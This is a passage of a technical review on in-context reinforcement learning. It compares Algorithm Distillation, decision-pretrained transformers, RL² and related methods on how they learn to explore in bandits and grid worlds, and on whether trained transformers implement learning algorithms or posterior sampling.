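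The modified DPT in the theorem even uses the effect. Within an episode, the network treats its own moves as those of an expert who knows the task. Its first steps towards a cell therefore raise the probability it assigns to goals in that direction, so it keeps moving that way. When the episode ends, the program adds the actual results to the context, and the network treats them as ordinary evidence.

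The noisy expert behind AD-epsilon also violates compliance, because its correct moves depend on where the goal is. This may do little harm in Dark Room, where visiting a cell shows whether the goal is there. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to have little effect when observations reveal a lot about the task.

### How well DPT explores in bandits

Lee and colleagues tested DPT on five-armed bandits. Each arm's mean reward was a random number between 0 and 1, and its rewards varied around that mean with a standard deviation of 0.3. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 examples with contexts of up to 500 pulls. For each context, they randomly chose the proportion of pulls each arm got, regardless of which arm was best.

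On 200 new bandits, DPT's regret over 500 rounds was about the same as UCB's and Thompson sampling's. Both were strong baselines, because the researchers used the best of several bonus sizes for UCB and gave Thompson sampling the correct noise level. Offline, DPT chose better arms than the greedy rule or LCB and matched Thompson sampling.

DPT's regret also stayed low with noise levels and binary rewards that did not occur in training. These changes are fairly mild, since the number of arms was still five.

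The most informative result comes from linear bandits, in which each arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of its features. The weights differ from task to task but the features stay the same, so pulling one arm gives information about the others. Lee and colleagues used ten arms with two features each and generated the contexts with a Thompson sampler that treated the arms as unrelated.

DPT had much lower regret than the Thompson sampler that supplied its contexts. It came close to LinUCB, a version of UCB that receives the features in advance, although DPT had to infer the connections between arms from its training examples. DPT could learn these connections because its training labels name the best arm, so using one arm's rewards to judge another reduces the loss. An AD transformer trained on the same histories would have to predict the Thompson sampler's next action, which would mean ignoring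 the connections as the sampler did.

### Reward enters through the labels

Reward affects DPT's exploration by determining which action is the correct label. If the label were the worst arm of a bandit instead of the best, the same training would produce a network that tries arms it is uncertain about to find the worst one. The network explores whatever leaves the label uncertain, so the designer's choice of label determines what the exploration is useful for.

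Finding the right labels can take a lot of trial and error. For the Dark Room experiment with PPO labels, Lee and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of 80 tasks for 1,000 episodes. A DPT trained on those agents' labels and experience did about as well as one trained on exact labels. The labels reflected the agents' finished policies rather than how they explored.

### Training without optimal labels

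Training an agent for every task is expensive, so several methods try to do without optimal labels. The Decision Importance Transformer (DIT) from Dong and colleagues uses recorded actions as labels and gives the better ones more weight:

L(w) = − Σ exp(A / η) · log P(a | s, D ; w)

A is the action's advantage, or how much more return the action brings than the recorded agent's average from the same state. The number η controls how strongly the advantage counts. Since the records don't say which task they come from, DIT first trains other transformers to estimate the advantage from the context. DIT matched Thompson sampling on bandits and did about as well as DPT in many tests.

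Some of DIT's exploration may have a different origin from DPT's. Suppose two arms have means of 0.8 and 0.5 and the records contain each equally often, which gives advantages of +0.15 and −0.15. Even if the context identifies the task perfectly, DIT's loss is lowest when the better arm has a probability of 0.57 for η = 1, or 0.95 for η = 0.1. The remaining probability comes from the recorded agent's pulls of the worse arm, not from doubt about which arm is better. With the same context, a perfectly trained DPT would pull the better arm every time.

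Random behaviour can be enough to produce labels in some tasks. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) describes State-Action Distillation, in which a program pulls every arm of a bandit at least N times and labels the arm with the best average. By the paper's formula, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the best arm leads by 0.1, about 2,900 pulls of each arm guarantee a correct label with 95 per cent probability. Halving the lead quadruples that number.

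In a grid, the program starts from a random cell and tries each possible first move, following each with random moves for a limited number of steps. The label is the first move that led to the goal soonest. This works only if the best first move is the same whether the agent then moves at random or acts optimally. Chen and Paternain show that this holds in their grids with a single goal, but with two rewards it depends on the details. For example, a short path along a cliff could be the best route for an agent that acts optimally but a terrible one for an agent that moves at random.

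When all the training data came from uniformly random behaviour, DIT's online regret on five-armed bandits was about 3.7 times that of State-Action Distillation. DIT was the best of the competing methods, but the comparison favours State-Action Distillation, which was designed for this kind of data. According to the State-Action Distillation paper, DIT needs more than 30 per cent of its data to come from well-trained policies.

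*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* combines DIT with preference feedback for cases where neither query states nor optimal labels are available. DIT needs rewards in its context, so the method fills them in with learned estimates when the network acts in a new task.

With weaker labels, what the transformer learns can again depend on the agent that collected the record. Lin and colleagues show this for an approximate DPT, in which the expert doesn't know the task and estimates the best action from the complete record, including the part the transformer has yet to see. If the recorded agent rarely pulled an arm, the estimate for that arm is poor, and the labels may keep naming other arms even when it is the best.

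GDPT, one of the variants that Chen and colleagues tested, drops optimal labels and predicts the next action and reward in the context. Its regret on one type of bandit closely followed that of Thompson sampling. But GDPT needs contexts from a capable learner, such as Thompson sampling, so its exploration comes from copying an agent that explores, as in AD.

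## How training on returns selects exploration

In training on returns, the network itself acts in the training tasks, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes its weights to make rewarding behaviour more likely. This requires no learner to copy and no expert to supply labels. Two groups published the idea at almost the same time. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, named the method after its two layers, a slow algorithm that trains the network over many tasks and a fast algorithm that the trained network carries out within each one. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, called it deep meta-reinforcement learning.

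### Memory and reward across episodes

In RL², each trial is a fixed number of episodes in one randomly drawn task. The network is recurrent, so it reads one step at a time and carries an internal state forward as memory. At each step it receives the current state of the task, its last action, the reward for that action and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Training resets this memory only when a new trial begins, so it carries over from one episode to the next within a trial.

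Training maximises the expected reward over the whole trial:

J(w) = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢ,ₜ ]

Here i numbers the episodes, t numbers the steps in each, and E is the average over tasks and over the network's own random choices. Duan and colleagues also discount later rewards slightly. The objective looks quite different from the two imitation losses:

AD: minimise − Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ ; w), where aₜ is the source algorithm's action

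DPT: minimise − Σ log P(a* | s, D ; w), where a* is the best action

RL²: maximise E[ Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢ,ₜ ], where the network's own actions bring the rewards

AD penalises a low probability for whatever the source did, even if the source wasted a step. DPT penalises any probability on actions other than the best one, so gathering information counts as an error whenever an expert would have had no need for it. RL² has no correct action at any step. In its simplest form, the outer algorithm moves the weights in the direction

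Σₜ (Rₜ − b) · ∇ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ ; w)

where Rₜ is the reward from step t to the end of the trial, b is the amount the network usually earns from that point, and ∇ log P is the change in the weights that makes action aₜ more likely. The log-probability is the same as in behaviour cloning. But the actions are the network's own, and each has a weight that is negative if the rest of the trial went worse than usual.

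The algorithm can reinforce exploration because Rₜ includes rewards from later episodes. An action that lowers reward in the current episode can still increase Rₜ if it raises later rewards enough to make up for the loss. If the sum stopped at the end of the episode, the same action would only lower Rₜ.

The outer algorithm can only reinforce actions the network has tried, and the first exploratory actions happen by chance. The network samples its actions, and Wang and colleagues also added a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, which they lowered to zero during training in their bandit experiments. Outcome-driven exploration therefore starts from the same kind of built-in randomness as the exploration in A3C's learning histories, but it then develops differently because the exploring network's returns determine which of its random actions it learns to repeat.

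### What the first agents learned

Duan and colleagues used their method, RL², to train networks on bandits whose arms had random success rates, then compared them with standard rules on 1,000 new bandits. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the average total reward was 83.5 for RL², 82.8 for the Gittins index, 82.4 for UCB1 and 76.7 for Thompson sampling. The Gittins index scores each arm separately and is optimal for independent arms when rewards are discounted and the game never ends. Duan and colleagues point out that most published rules are designed to keep regret low in the long run, which leaves some room to beat them over a fixed number of pulls.

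In the hardest setting, however, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned less reward than the Gittins index (438.9 versus 463.7). To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict the Gittins index's actions, and the trained network performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found. When a good exploration strategy already exists, imitating it may be easier than finding one through reinforcement learning.

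Trial length also affects how much exploration is worthwhile. In random tasks with ten states and five actions, RL² beat all the hand-designed methods when the trial had 10, 25 or 50 episodes, and fell behind the best of them at 75 and 100. Each task takes 140 numbers to describe, too many to estimate well in ten short episodes. Duan and colleagues suggest that their network learned to stop exploring sooner than the hand-designed methods, which is sensible when little time remains to use what it learns.

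In another test, a network trained with RL² searched for a hidden target in small 3D mazes, with two episodes per maze. In the best training run, successful searches took an average of 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. The network occasionally failed to retain the target's location and searched again, and results varied a lot between training runs.

Wang and colleagues found that their agent beat Thompson sampling and UCB on two-armed bandits, though not the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance. The outer algorithm still used rewards to adjust the weights, but the network had no way to learn which arm was better in the bandit it was playing.

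### The Bayes-optimal limit

If training on returns worked perfectly, the result would be a Bayes-optimal policy. No other policy that sees only the history could earn more on average over the training tasks in the given number of steps. One can define it by working backwards from the last step. Let b be the agent's belief, meaning the probability of each task given the history so far. The value of an action is

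Q(b, a) = Σₓ P(x | b, a) · [ r(x) + maxₐ′ Q(b′, a′) ]

where x is anything the agent might observe after the action, r(x) is the reward that comes with it, and b′ is the belief after seeing x. When no steps remain, Q is 0. The formula contains no bonus for exploring. Information matters only because a better-informed belief b′ can lead to more reward later.

This policy is easy to define but usually impossible to compute. Russo and Van Roy (2014) note in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* that even storing it is generally infeasible. Training on returns is an attempt to approximate it from experience.

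In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested how close networks can get to optimal behavior on tasks with known solutions, including four kinds of two-armed bandit with 20 pulls each. They trained ten networks per task and compared their rewards with those of an optimal player using the Gittins index. They compared rewards rather than choices because policies that choose different arms can be equally good. The networks' rewards were almost indistinguishable from the optimal player's.

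Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with the information an optimal player needs. When each arm either gives a reward or does not, that information is only the number of successes and failures for each arm. A separate network could translate the trained network's internal state into these counts well enough to reproduce its play. Translating the counts back into internal states was less accurate, probably because the trained network also stored details such as the order of events. However, the internal states of untrained bandit networks matched the counts about as well, since a large recurrent network retains information about its inputs even without training. The trained networks' behaviour is therefore stronger evidence than the match between their internal states and the counts.

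These are tiny problems, and Mikulik and colleagues claim optimality only where the network can represent the best policy and training converges to it. The policy is also optimal only for the training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on two-armed bandits whose success rates always summed to 1, so pulling either arm gave information about both. The agents used this to match the Gittins index on these bandits, but on bandits with independent arms they did worse than an agent trained on independent arms.

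### Ten doors and a sign

A constructed example shows how the three methods differ. It is a longer version of the task with ten doors and a notice. Each game lasts T rounds, and in each round the agent either opens a door or reads the notice. One door gives a reward of 1 every time the agent opens it, and the others give 0. The rewarded door is chosen at random for each game and stays the same throughout the game. Reading the notice gives a reward of 0 and shows the number of the rewarded door.

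Posterior sampling is equally likely to choose the paying door first, second, and so on. It fails 4.5 times on average before finding that door, so with at least ten rounds it earns an average of T − 4.5. In shorter games it may run out of rounds before finding the door, and it earns an average of T(T + 1)/20. An agent that reads the sign first loses one round and earns T − 1.

| Rounds (T) | Posterior sampling | Reading the sign first |
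|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 19 |

The formula for Q gives the same answer at T = 2. Reading earns no reward in the first round but guarantees a reward of 1 in the second, so its value is 0 + 1 = 1. Opening a door has the value 0.1 · (1 + 1) + 0.9 · (0 + 1/9) = 0.3. At T = 1 there is no second round, so reading has no value.

The sign's value also depends on how many doors could still be correct. With K possible doors and enough rounds, searching takes an average of (K − 1)/2 failed rounds, while reading the sign always uses one round. The two are equal at three doors, and a Bayes-optimal agent would ignore the sign when only two doors are left.

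An ideal DPT never reads the sign, because reading the sign is never the label, but it does learn what the sign means. If the training contexts come from random actions, many of them include a reading, and the label in each of those is the door whose number the sign showed. DPT would go straight to the right door if it were given a context with a reading in it, but it never creates such a context when acting on its own.

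AD reads the sign only as often as its source did. Suppose the source is A3C, learning a single game from scratch over many attempts. It may read the sign by accident, which reveals a number but gives no reward. The number never changes within that game, so A3C cannot learn that it would indicate a different door in a different game. Since reading the sign earns less than opening the rewarded door, A3C gradually stops reading it. AD's transformer is trained on many games and might learn that the number matches the door the source eventually settles on. It could then use the number when it happened to read the sign, but its training would still not lead it to read the sign more often than the source did.

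A network trained on returns can learn the whole strategy. The same network plays many games, so its weights can link the number on the sign to a door. When it reads the sign and then opens that door, it earns more than it would by searching, so the outer algorithm makes both actions more likely. If every training game lasts one round, the same algorithm makes reading the sign less likely.

### Choosing actions for what they reveal

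A hand-designed rule can also find the sign. Russo and Van Roy's information-directed sampling chooses the probabilities π over actions that minimise

Δ(π)² / g(π)

where Δ is the expected regret in the current round and g is the expected information gain about which action is best. They measure the gain by the fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that equals log K when K answers are equally likely.

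In the first round of the door game, reading the sign has a regret of 1 and a gain of log 10, or about 2.30, because it removes all uncertainty. Its ratio is 0.43. Opening a door has an expected regret of 0.9 and a gain of only 0.33, because the door is usually empty, which leaves nine others. Its ratio is about 2.5, so an agent following the rule reads the sign.

Russo and Van Roy designed the method partly for cases like this, where an action is useful for what it reveals about other actions. But the method requires the agent to know in advance what the sign means. It also ignores how many rounds remain, because they designed it for long problems, so an agent with one round left would still read the sign and earn nothing.

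An AD transformer trained on histories from this rule would also learn to read the sign, so AD's limitation in the example comes from the source of its training histories.

Wang and colleagues trained an agent on a very similar problem, a bandit with 11 arms and five pulls. One arm gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount identifying the arm that gave 5. On the first pull, this informative arm gave 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for each other arm. The agent learned to pull it once and then pull the best arm four times. This gives an average total reward of 20.55, compared with about 11 for a search that ignores the informative arm. Thompson sampling was given the true range of possible tasks but still searched without using the informative arm. UCB did worse because it pulls every untried arm before repeating one, even after finding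 the best arm.

### When training misses the sign

An agent has to do two things to profit from the sign. It has to read it, and it has to open the right door afterwards. Suppose an agent already searches well but hasn't learned to follow the sign, and let q be the probability that it opens the correct door right after reading. If it opens a different door, it fails once and then needs four more failures on average to search the other nine. With at least 11 rounds, reading first therefore earns

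T − 1 − 5 · (1 − q)

An agent that reads the sign but ignores the number has q = 0.1 and earns T − 5.5, one less than if it had skipped the sign. Reading earns more than searching only when q is above 0.3. Below that level, the outer algorithm makes reading less likely, so the agent has fewer chances to learn what the number means. Training therefore succeeds only if q rises above 0.3 before reading becomes too rare.

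Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. They study it in a bandit where one action reveals the task during a first, exploratory episode and another action earns the reward in the next. Rewards in the exploratory episode do not count, so exploring does not lower the agent's return. But the revealing action appears worthless until the agent can use what it reveals. An epsilon-greedy agent therefore tries it only occasionally, for example about once in 80 episodes with eight actions and ε at 0.1. The agent eventually learns, but it needs a great deal of experience.

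In one of their grid worlds, four coloured buses lead to four possible goals, and the destinations change from task to task. A map shows where every bus goes. Two methods that train exploration and exploitation together, including a variant of RL², did no better than an agent that never explored. Their agents walked to the goal and ignored both the buses and the map. Even ideal Thompson sampling fell short, because an agent using it rides the one bus it guesses will lead to the current goal and never consults the map.

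Liu and colleagues' own method, DREAM, trains the two skills separately. During training, each task has an identification number. One part of the system turns that number into a code z and learns to act well with z as input, while a penalty removes everything from z that doesn't help to earn reward. The explorer doesn't receive the number. For each step it gets the reward

log q(z | history after the step) − log q(z | history before the step) − c

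where q is the probability that a decoder assigns to the correct code, and c is a small cost per step. In the ten-door game, z would stand for the paying door. Once the decoder has learned to interpret the sign, reading it raises q from 1/10 to 1 and earns about 2.3, less the cost of the step. The explorer gets this reward even if the part that opens doors is still unskilled.

DREAM learned to use the map. In a 3D room, it was also the only method that learned to walk around a barrier and read a sign showing the colour of the object to collect. The agents trained in the usual way avoided all the objects, because collecting the wrong one lost them a point, and they earned almost no reward.

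DREAM rewards its explorer for information itself, so its exploration isn't imitated, but it doesn't quite fit the definition of outcome-driven exploration either. The penalty on z determines which information earns reward. In a version of the bus world with extra buses that never helped to reach a goal, DREAM ignored those buses. When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty, the explorer spent its time riding them and the returns were low.

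### When exploring costs reward first

Exploration is even harder to discover when a safe alternative gives a high reward. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) tested this on bandits with 100 pulls. The first arm always gave a reward of 0.5. The other arms averaged 0, but the best of them in a given bandit could give much more. To do well, an agent had to give up the guaranteed reward while it looked for a better arm, then keep pulling that arm.

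Four of the five RL² networks learned to pull only the guaranteed arm and earned exactly 50. The fifth did better, which brought the average to 56.1. Thompson sampling earned 123.3 and UCB1 116.8 on the same problem, so the better arms could be found. Norman and Clune attribute the failure to early training, when a network doesn't reliably return to a good arm after finding one, so leaving the guaranteed arm lowers its total reward. Training then makes it leave less often, and it never gets the practice it would need for exploration to increase its reward.

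The obstacle was indeed the reward that RL² had to give up to explore. When Norman and Clune lowered the guaranteed reward from 0.5 to 0, RL² earned high rewards and sampled the arms much as the standard rules do. It had done very badly on the original bandits, even though they offered strictly more reward.

Their remedy, First-Explore, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. It scores an exploratory episode by how well the exploiting policy does next, and ignores the reward lost while exploring. After training, the researchers choose how many episodes to explore before switching to the exploiting policy. First-Explore earned 127.7 on the bandits with the guaranteed arm, more than either standard rule.

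First-Explore trains its explorer to predict recorded actions, using a cross-entropy loss like the one in behaviour cloning. But the recordings are the explorer's own episodes, and only those that led to better exploitation stay in the training set, so its exploration is outcome-driven.

Wang and colleagues' agent found its informative arm when these other agents failed, probably in part because reading the information took a single pull, while Liu and colleagues' agents had to walk to a map or around a barrier. The strong bonus for varied actions early in training may also have kept the informative arm in use until the agent had learned to interpret it. The alternative was also less attractive than in Norman and Clune's bandits, because no arm offered a known, above-average reward from the start. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time across the three set-ups, so their relative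 importance is uncertain.

The problem may also affect much larger systems. AdA, a 2023 agent trained on returns over a huge range of simulated tasks, adapted to difficult new ones about as quickly as people do. Norman and Clune note that, according to its developers, AdA always maximised the reward of the current episode rather than the total across episodes. Norman and Clune suspect, but did not test, that its success depends on tasks where exploring does not require giving up reward in the current episode.

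One disadvantage of First-Explore is that its exploring policy ignores negative rewards, so penalties for dangerous actions have little effect on it. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot cook that tries out mistakes in a real kitchen, and they suggest adding a safety penalty to the explorer's training. They also believe that a suitable series of increasingly difficult tasks could give such a policy something like curiosity, although they did not test for it in their experiments.

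## Whether an imitating transformer runs a learning algorithm

A transformer trained by Algorithm Distillation (AD) improves at new tasks, and any of three mechanisms could explain the improvement. It may follow a fixed search routine, such as wandering until it finds a cell that gives a reward and then returning to that cell. It may run a general learning algorithm, which can improve its estimates from whatever rewards it gets. Or it may keep a probability distribution over possible tasks and update it after every observation.

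These possibilities lead to different behaviour when conditions change.

| Change | Fixed search routine | General learning algorithm | Belief about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of task | Fails, unless the routine happens to suit it | Still improves, perhaps slowly | Fails if training gave the task no probability |
| A longer run | No further gain once the search succeeds | Can keep improving | Improves until the evidence settles which task it is |
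| The same evidence in another order | Depends on the routine | Changes the result for some algorithms | No effect, if the task stays the same |

The order of the evidence matters for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value Q of each action a in each state s. After a reward r and a move to state s′, it updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α is the step size and γ is the weight on later rewards. Suppose an agent moves from A to B for no reward, then from B to the exit for a reward of 1. All values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. Updating A first gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 0.5. Updating B first gives B the same 0.5 but A a value of 0.25. A belief would be the same either way, because the agent has learned the same two facts.

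The categories overlap. UCB is a learning algorithm, but a belief about a simple bandit depends on the same counts and averages that UCB keeps.

### A simpler explanation for Algorithm Distillation

Soon after the AD paper appeared in 2022, a critic objected that its experiments do not establish in-context reinforcement learning. The tasks in Dark Room differ only in which cell is the goal, and the goal does not move, so one rewarded episode reveals everything the agent needs to know. A network could do well by returning to the cell where it got a reward, and by moving more or less at random if its context contains no reward. The critic added that the network might also play badly when its context looks like the early training of a poor learner. None of this requires planning or balancing exploration and exploitation.

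The critic also suggested that Expert Distillation fails because expert recordings never show what to do after a failure, so the network probably picks some goal and keeps walking there whatever happens. If an AD network trained on Dark Room could learn a different kind of task in context, such as collecting keys to open boxes, that would be strong evidence for a general algorithm.

Of the other readers, one accepted that the simple explanation might be right but thought the transformer could also be distilling an algorithm to some extent, and expected later work to use broader tasks. Another found the result unsurprising because sequence models can simulate many kinds of agent, including a rough learning algorithm. On this view, the transformer does produce learning, but only as part of predicting a learner.

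Another reply was that in Watermaze the agent has to find its way from images. That makes navigation harder, but a network that can navigate still only needs to return to where it last succeeded. Readers also wondered why the transformer did so much better than the slow learner it was supposed to imitate, and suggested that repeating a success is an easy pattern to learn. Laskin and colleagues recorded each history from a single actor, which explains at least part of the gap.

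Laskin and colleagues' experiment with prefilled contexts partly tests these ideas. AD improved on the partly trained policy whose data filled its context, while Expert Distillation roughly maintained that policy's performance.

Expert Distillation's returns are related to the policy in its context, which they wouldn't be if it always walked to a goal picked independently of that context. It may have learned to continue whatever behaviour the context contains, which works in expert recordings because each episode resembles the one before.

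If AD follows the simple rule, its return should jump as soon as the context contains a reward. The network would then walk straight to the goal and stay there, earning about 16.5 on average in a 20-step episode. In the experiment, AD took longer to become optimal when the initial policy was worse. This fits both the critic's refined rule and a network that imitates gradual learning. The simple rule could also produce this result, because the published curves average many runs. Worse policies leave fewer rewards in the context, so more runs would have to search for the goal first, and averaging jumps that happen at different times gives a gradual rise.

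The experiment does not show how general AD's improvement is, because the test tasks were still Dark Room tasks. Laskin and colleagues also found that the network drew on several past episodes in its context, but a simple routine would need those episodes too.

The bandit results are harder for the critic to explain. Each arm gives rewards by chance, so one reward doesn't identify the best of ten arms, and returning to the first arm that gives a reward is the greedy mistake. AD scored nearly as well as UCB, so it must have compared results over many pulls. But every task it faced was a ten-armed bandit, so the results don't show whether it could learn anything else.

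### What a transformer can represent

A transformer can run general learning algorithms. Lin and colleagues proved this by working out suitable weights by hand. One of their networks closely approximates LinUCB, which estimates how much each feature of an arm contributes to its reward. The network starts with a rough estimate, and its layers correct it in small steps. The number of layers needed grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds. Other constructions reproduce Thompson sampling for linear bandits and UCB-VI, an extension of UCB to tasks with several states.

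They also bounded the regret of a transformer trained on LinUCB's histories. Leaving out constants, the bound is

d · √T · log T + T² · √( log(N · T / δ) / n )

where d is the number of features, n is the number of histories, N measures how many different behaviours the network could represent, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. LinUCB's own regret gives the first part, and the rest is the cost of imperfect imitation.

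The guarantee requires an enormous amount of data. In the construction, log N can grow as fast as T^3.5, so limiting the reward lost through imitation to about √T takes a number of histories that grows as T^6.5. For 100 rounds this is about ten trillion, ignoring the other factors. AD succeeded with a few thousand histories, which the bound is far too loose to explain.

A network that can represent an algorithm may still fail to learn it. The proof assumes that training finds the weights that best fit the data, but real training adjusts the weights in small steps and may not find them. The bound also applies only to new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. If those tasks are as narrow as Dark Room, a simple routine and a general algorithm might fit the histories almost equally well.

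### What training has produced

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, studied whether training actually leads to such an algorithm. One of their targets was SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that uses the next action the agent actually took instead of the best one. It describes each state and action by a list of features φ and estimates their value as v · φ, where v is a list of adjustable numbers. After n steps, it updates

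v′ = v + (α / n) · Σᵢ [ rᵢ₊₁ + γ v · φᵢ₊₁ − v · φᵢ ] · φᵢ

Liang and Lai showed that a very small transformer, with one simplified attention layer, can calculate this update exactly. The same holds for an actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy as well as its value estimates. They also proved that training converges to the exact update if the network's weights start close enough to the solution.

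In practice, training could start from small random weights. After 5,000 randomly generated tasks with nine states and four actions, the learned weights matched the hand-built pattern almost perfectly. On 100 new random tasks, the network's returns closely followed those of the real algorithms. The SARSA network also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task quite unlike its training tasks, and its result matched real SARSA's to two decimal places.

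This is good evidence of a general learning algorithm, but the network had much more help than an AD transformer gets. The training loss compared its output with the correct new value of v, and its input included the current v. An AD transformer never receives v. When Liang and Lai removed some precalculated quantities from the actor-critic network's input, the network no longer recovered the exact policy update.

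Their transformers also don't explore on their own. In the SARSA experiment, a separate program used the updated values to choose actions and took a random action 10 per cent of the time.

Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, came closer to AD by training a transformer to predict actions. They recorded 22,000 runs of Q-learning on random tasks with up to eight states and four actions. At each step, the transformer predicted the action that Q-learning currently rated highest. It had one memory token per action. Each token was a list of numbers that the transformer could update and pass to the next step.

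The training loss didn't include Q-learning's table of values, but Anand and colleagues could read the table from the memory tokens with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to convert a network's internal numbers into another quantity. A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so the behavioural tests matter too. On recorded runs, the transformer chose the action Q-learning rated highest in 87 per cent of steps. A version that could store only ordinary vocabulary tokens did so in 46 per cent. The transformer's choices agreed best with a Q-learner that used the teacher's γ of 0.9, and worst with one that ignored later rewards.

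Acting on its own, the transformer earned 44 per cent of the optimal return, compared with 55 per cent for Q-learning and 29 per cent for random actions, so it achieved a little over half of Q-learning's gain over random play. It kept improving in tasks of 1,000 steps, although its training runs had at most 200 steps. A fixed routine would not easily explain that improvement. However, the test tasks were still small random ones, and the design gave the network a convenient place to store each column of the table.

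These returns also depended on exploration supplied by the program, which replaced 20 per cent of the network's actions with random ones. Without these random actions, every learner in the comparison, including Q-learning, earned only 27 to 34 per cent of the optimal return. Each training label was the action with the highest estimated value, so the transformer could learn how Q-learning evaluates actions without learning to explore.

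### When the network learns a belief instead

Anand and colleagues ran another experiment that helps distinguish an algorithm from a belief. In each round, four experts of unknown reliability predicted a yes-or-no outcome, and the transformer then made its own prediction. The transformer had nothing to explore, because it saw everyone's result after each round. They trained it on the true outcomes, not to copy any algorithm.

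A standard method for this problem, multiplicative weights, reduces an expert's influence by a fixed factor after each mistake. An ideal Bayesian also counts mistakes but uses them to estimate each expert's accuracy, and it reverses the advice of experts who are usually wrong. The transformer's votes agreed with the Bayesian's more than 85 per cent of the time. After 1,000 rounds, the transformer had made about 21 fewer mistakes than the best single expert, while the Bayesian had made about 28 fewer and multiplicative weights about 5 more.

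When Anand and colleagues changed the data so that multiplicative weights was the ideal Bayesian method, a transformer trained on the new data reproduced that method's predictions almost exactly. A network trained on correct answers naturally approximates a posterior over the tasks in its training data. The posterior-sampling theorem gives the same result for decision pretraining, but it assumes perfect training.

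### Testing for posterior sampling

Chen and colleagues tested whether trained transformers meet conditions that every posterior sampler must satisfy. They used a broad definition, in which a network is a posterior sampler if some set of starting probabilities and some rule K give

P(a | D) = Σ_M P(M | D) · K(a | M)

Here D is the context, M is a possible task, and K is a policy for acting in M that does not depend on the context. If K always picks the best arm, this is Thompson sampling.

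One condition is that two contexts with the same sufficient statistics, the summary of the evidence that a belief depends on, must produce the same action probabilities. For the bandits with unrelated arms in these tests, the sufficient statistics are each arm's number of pulls and total reward. If an arm has two successes in five pulls, it makes no difference whether the successes came first or last.

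The other condition is the martingale property. An agent's belief after seeing new evidence must equal its current belief on average, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each piece of evidence is. In the game with a prize behind one of three doors, door 2 starts with a probability of 1/3. If the player opens door 1 and finds the prize, the probability for door 2 falls to 0, and if door 1 is empty, it rises to 1/2. The average is 1/3 · 0 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, the same as before. A posterior sampler's action probabilities must likewise stay the same on average when it generates its own future actions and rewards.

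Chen and colleagues tested DPT and two variants that also predict rewards: GDPT, which imitates Thompson sampling, and DPT′, which predicts the best arm and its reward. The tests covered bandits with normally distributed rewards, bandits with yes-or-no rewards, and linear bandits.

To test whether the networks used only sufficient statistics, the researchers changed 5,000 contexts in ways that left those statistics the same. One change sorted the pulls from lowest to highest reward. The other, which they did not use for yes-or-no rewards, replaced each arm's individual rewards with new random values that had the same average. They then tested whether the average change in each arm's probability was zero. DPT failed all 56 of its tests, and the other networks failed all of theirs.

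The martingale test can't be applied to DPT because DPT cannot generate rewards. To test the variants, Chen and colleagues had each network continue a starting context 5,000 times with its own predicted actions and rewards. DPT′ failed every test, and GDPT passed only two, both with yes-or-no rewards. GDPT failed on bandits with normally distributed rewards even though its regret there stayed close to Thompson sampling's, so similar performance alone doesn't show that a network is a posterior sampler.

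Chen and colleagues also built versions of DPT and DPT′ that ignore the order of the context. These versions passed the sorting test by design but still failed when the individual rewards changed, and the DPT′ version still failed the martingale test. Sensitivity to order was therefore not the main problem.

### What the failures mean

If the tests' assumptions hold, the failures rule out exact posterior sampling, but they do not measure how far the networks are from it. With 5,000 contexts, even a small average difference gives a tiny p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the true difference were zero. For a single arm, an average shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹².

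Some of the test contexts were also unlike any in the networks' training data. A long context with all its rewards in ascending order would almost never occur by chance. The replacement rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.58 before centring, almost twice the 0.3 of real rewards, and a Bayesian who was unsure about the noise level could reasonably respond to that difference. An ideal posterior sampler that knew the noise level would pass these tests anyway, but a network could fail them and still be close to an ideal sampler in the contexts it normally receives.

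The martingale property may not be a fair test of DPT′, because even perfect training would not produce it. Suppose arm 1 pays half the time, and arm 2 pays either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, with equal probability. A perfectly trained DPT′ picks each arm half the time. But it predicts the reward of the best arm, so whenever it picks arm 2 it generates rewards as if arm 2 paid 90 per cent of the time. Feeding the generated pulls and rewards back into the context raises the average probability that it picks arm 2 next from 0.5 to 0.66. GDPT learns from the rewards that actually followed each pull, so its failures are more informative.

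A failed test also doesn't show that a network lacks a learning algorithm. A perfect copy of UCB would pass the tests of sufficient statistics in ordinary bandits but fail the martingale test, because its exploration bonus makes it certain to pull an arm it has rarely tried now and predictably less likely to pull it later. A perfect copy of Q-learning could fail when the same evidence is presented in a different order. Passing wouldn't prove much either, because a network that ignored its context and picked arms at random would satisfy both conditions.

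## Robustness and generality in small trained agents

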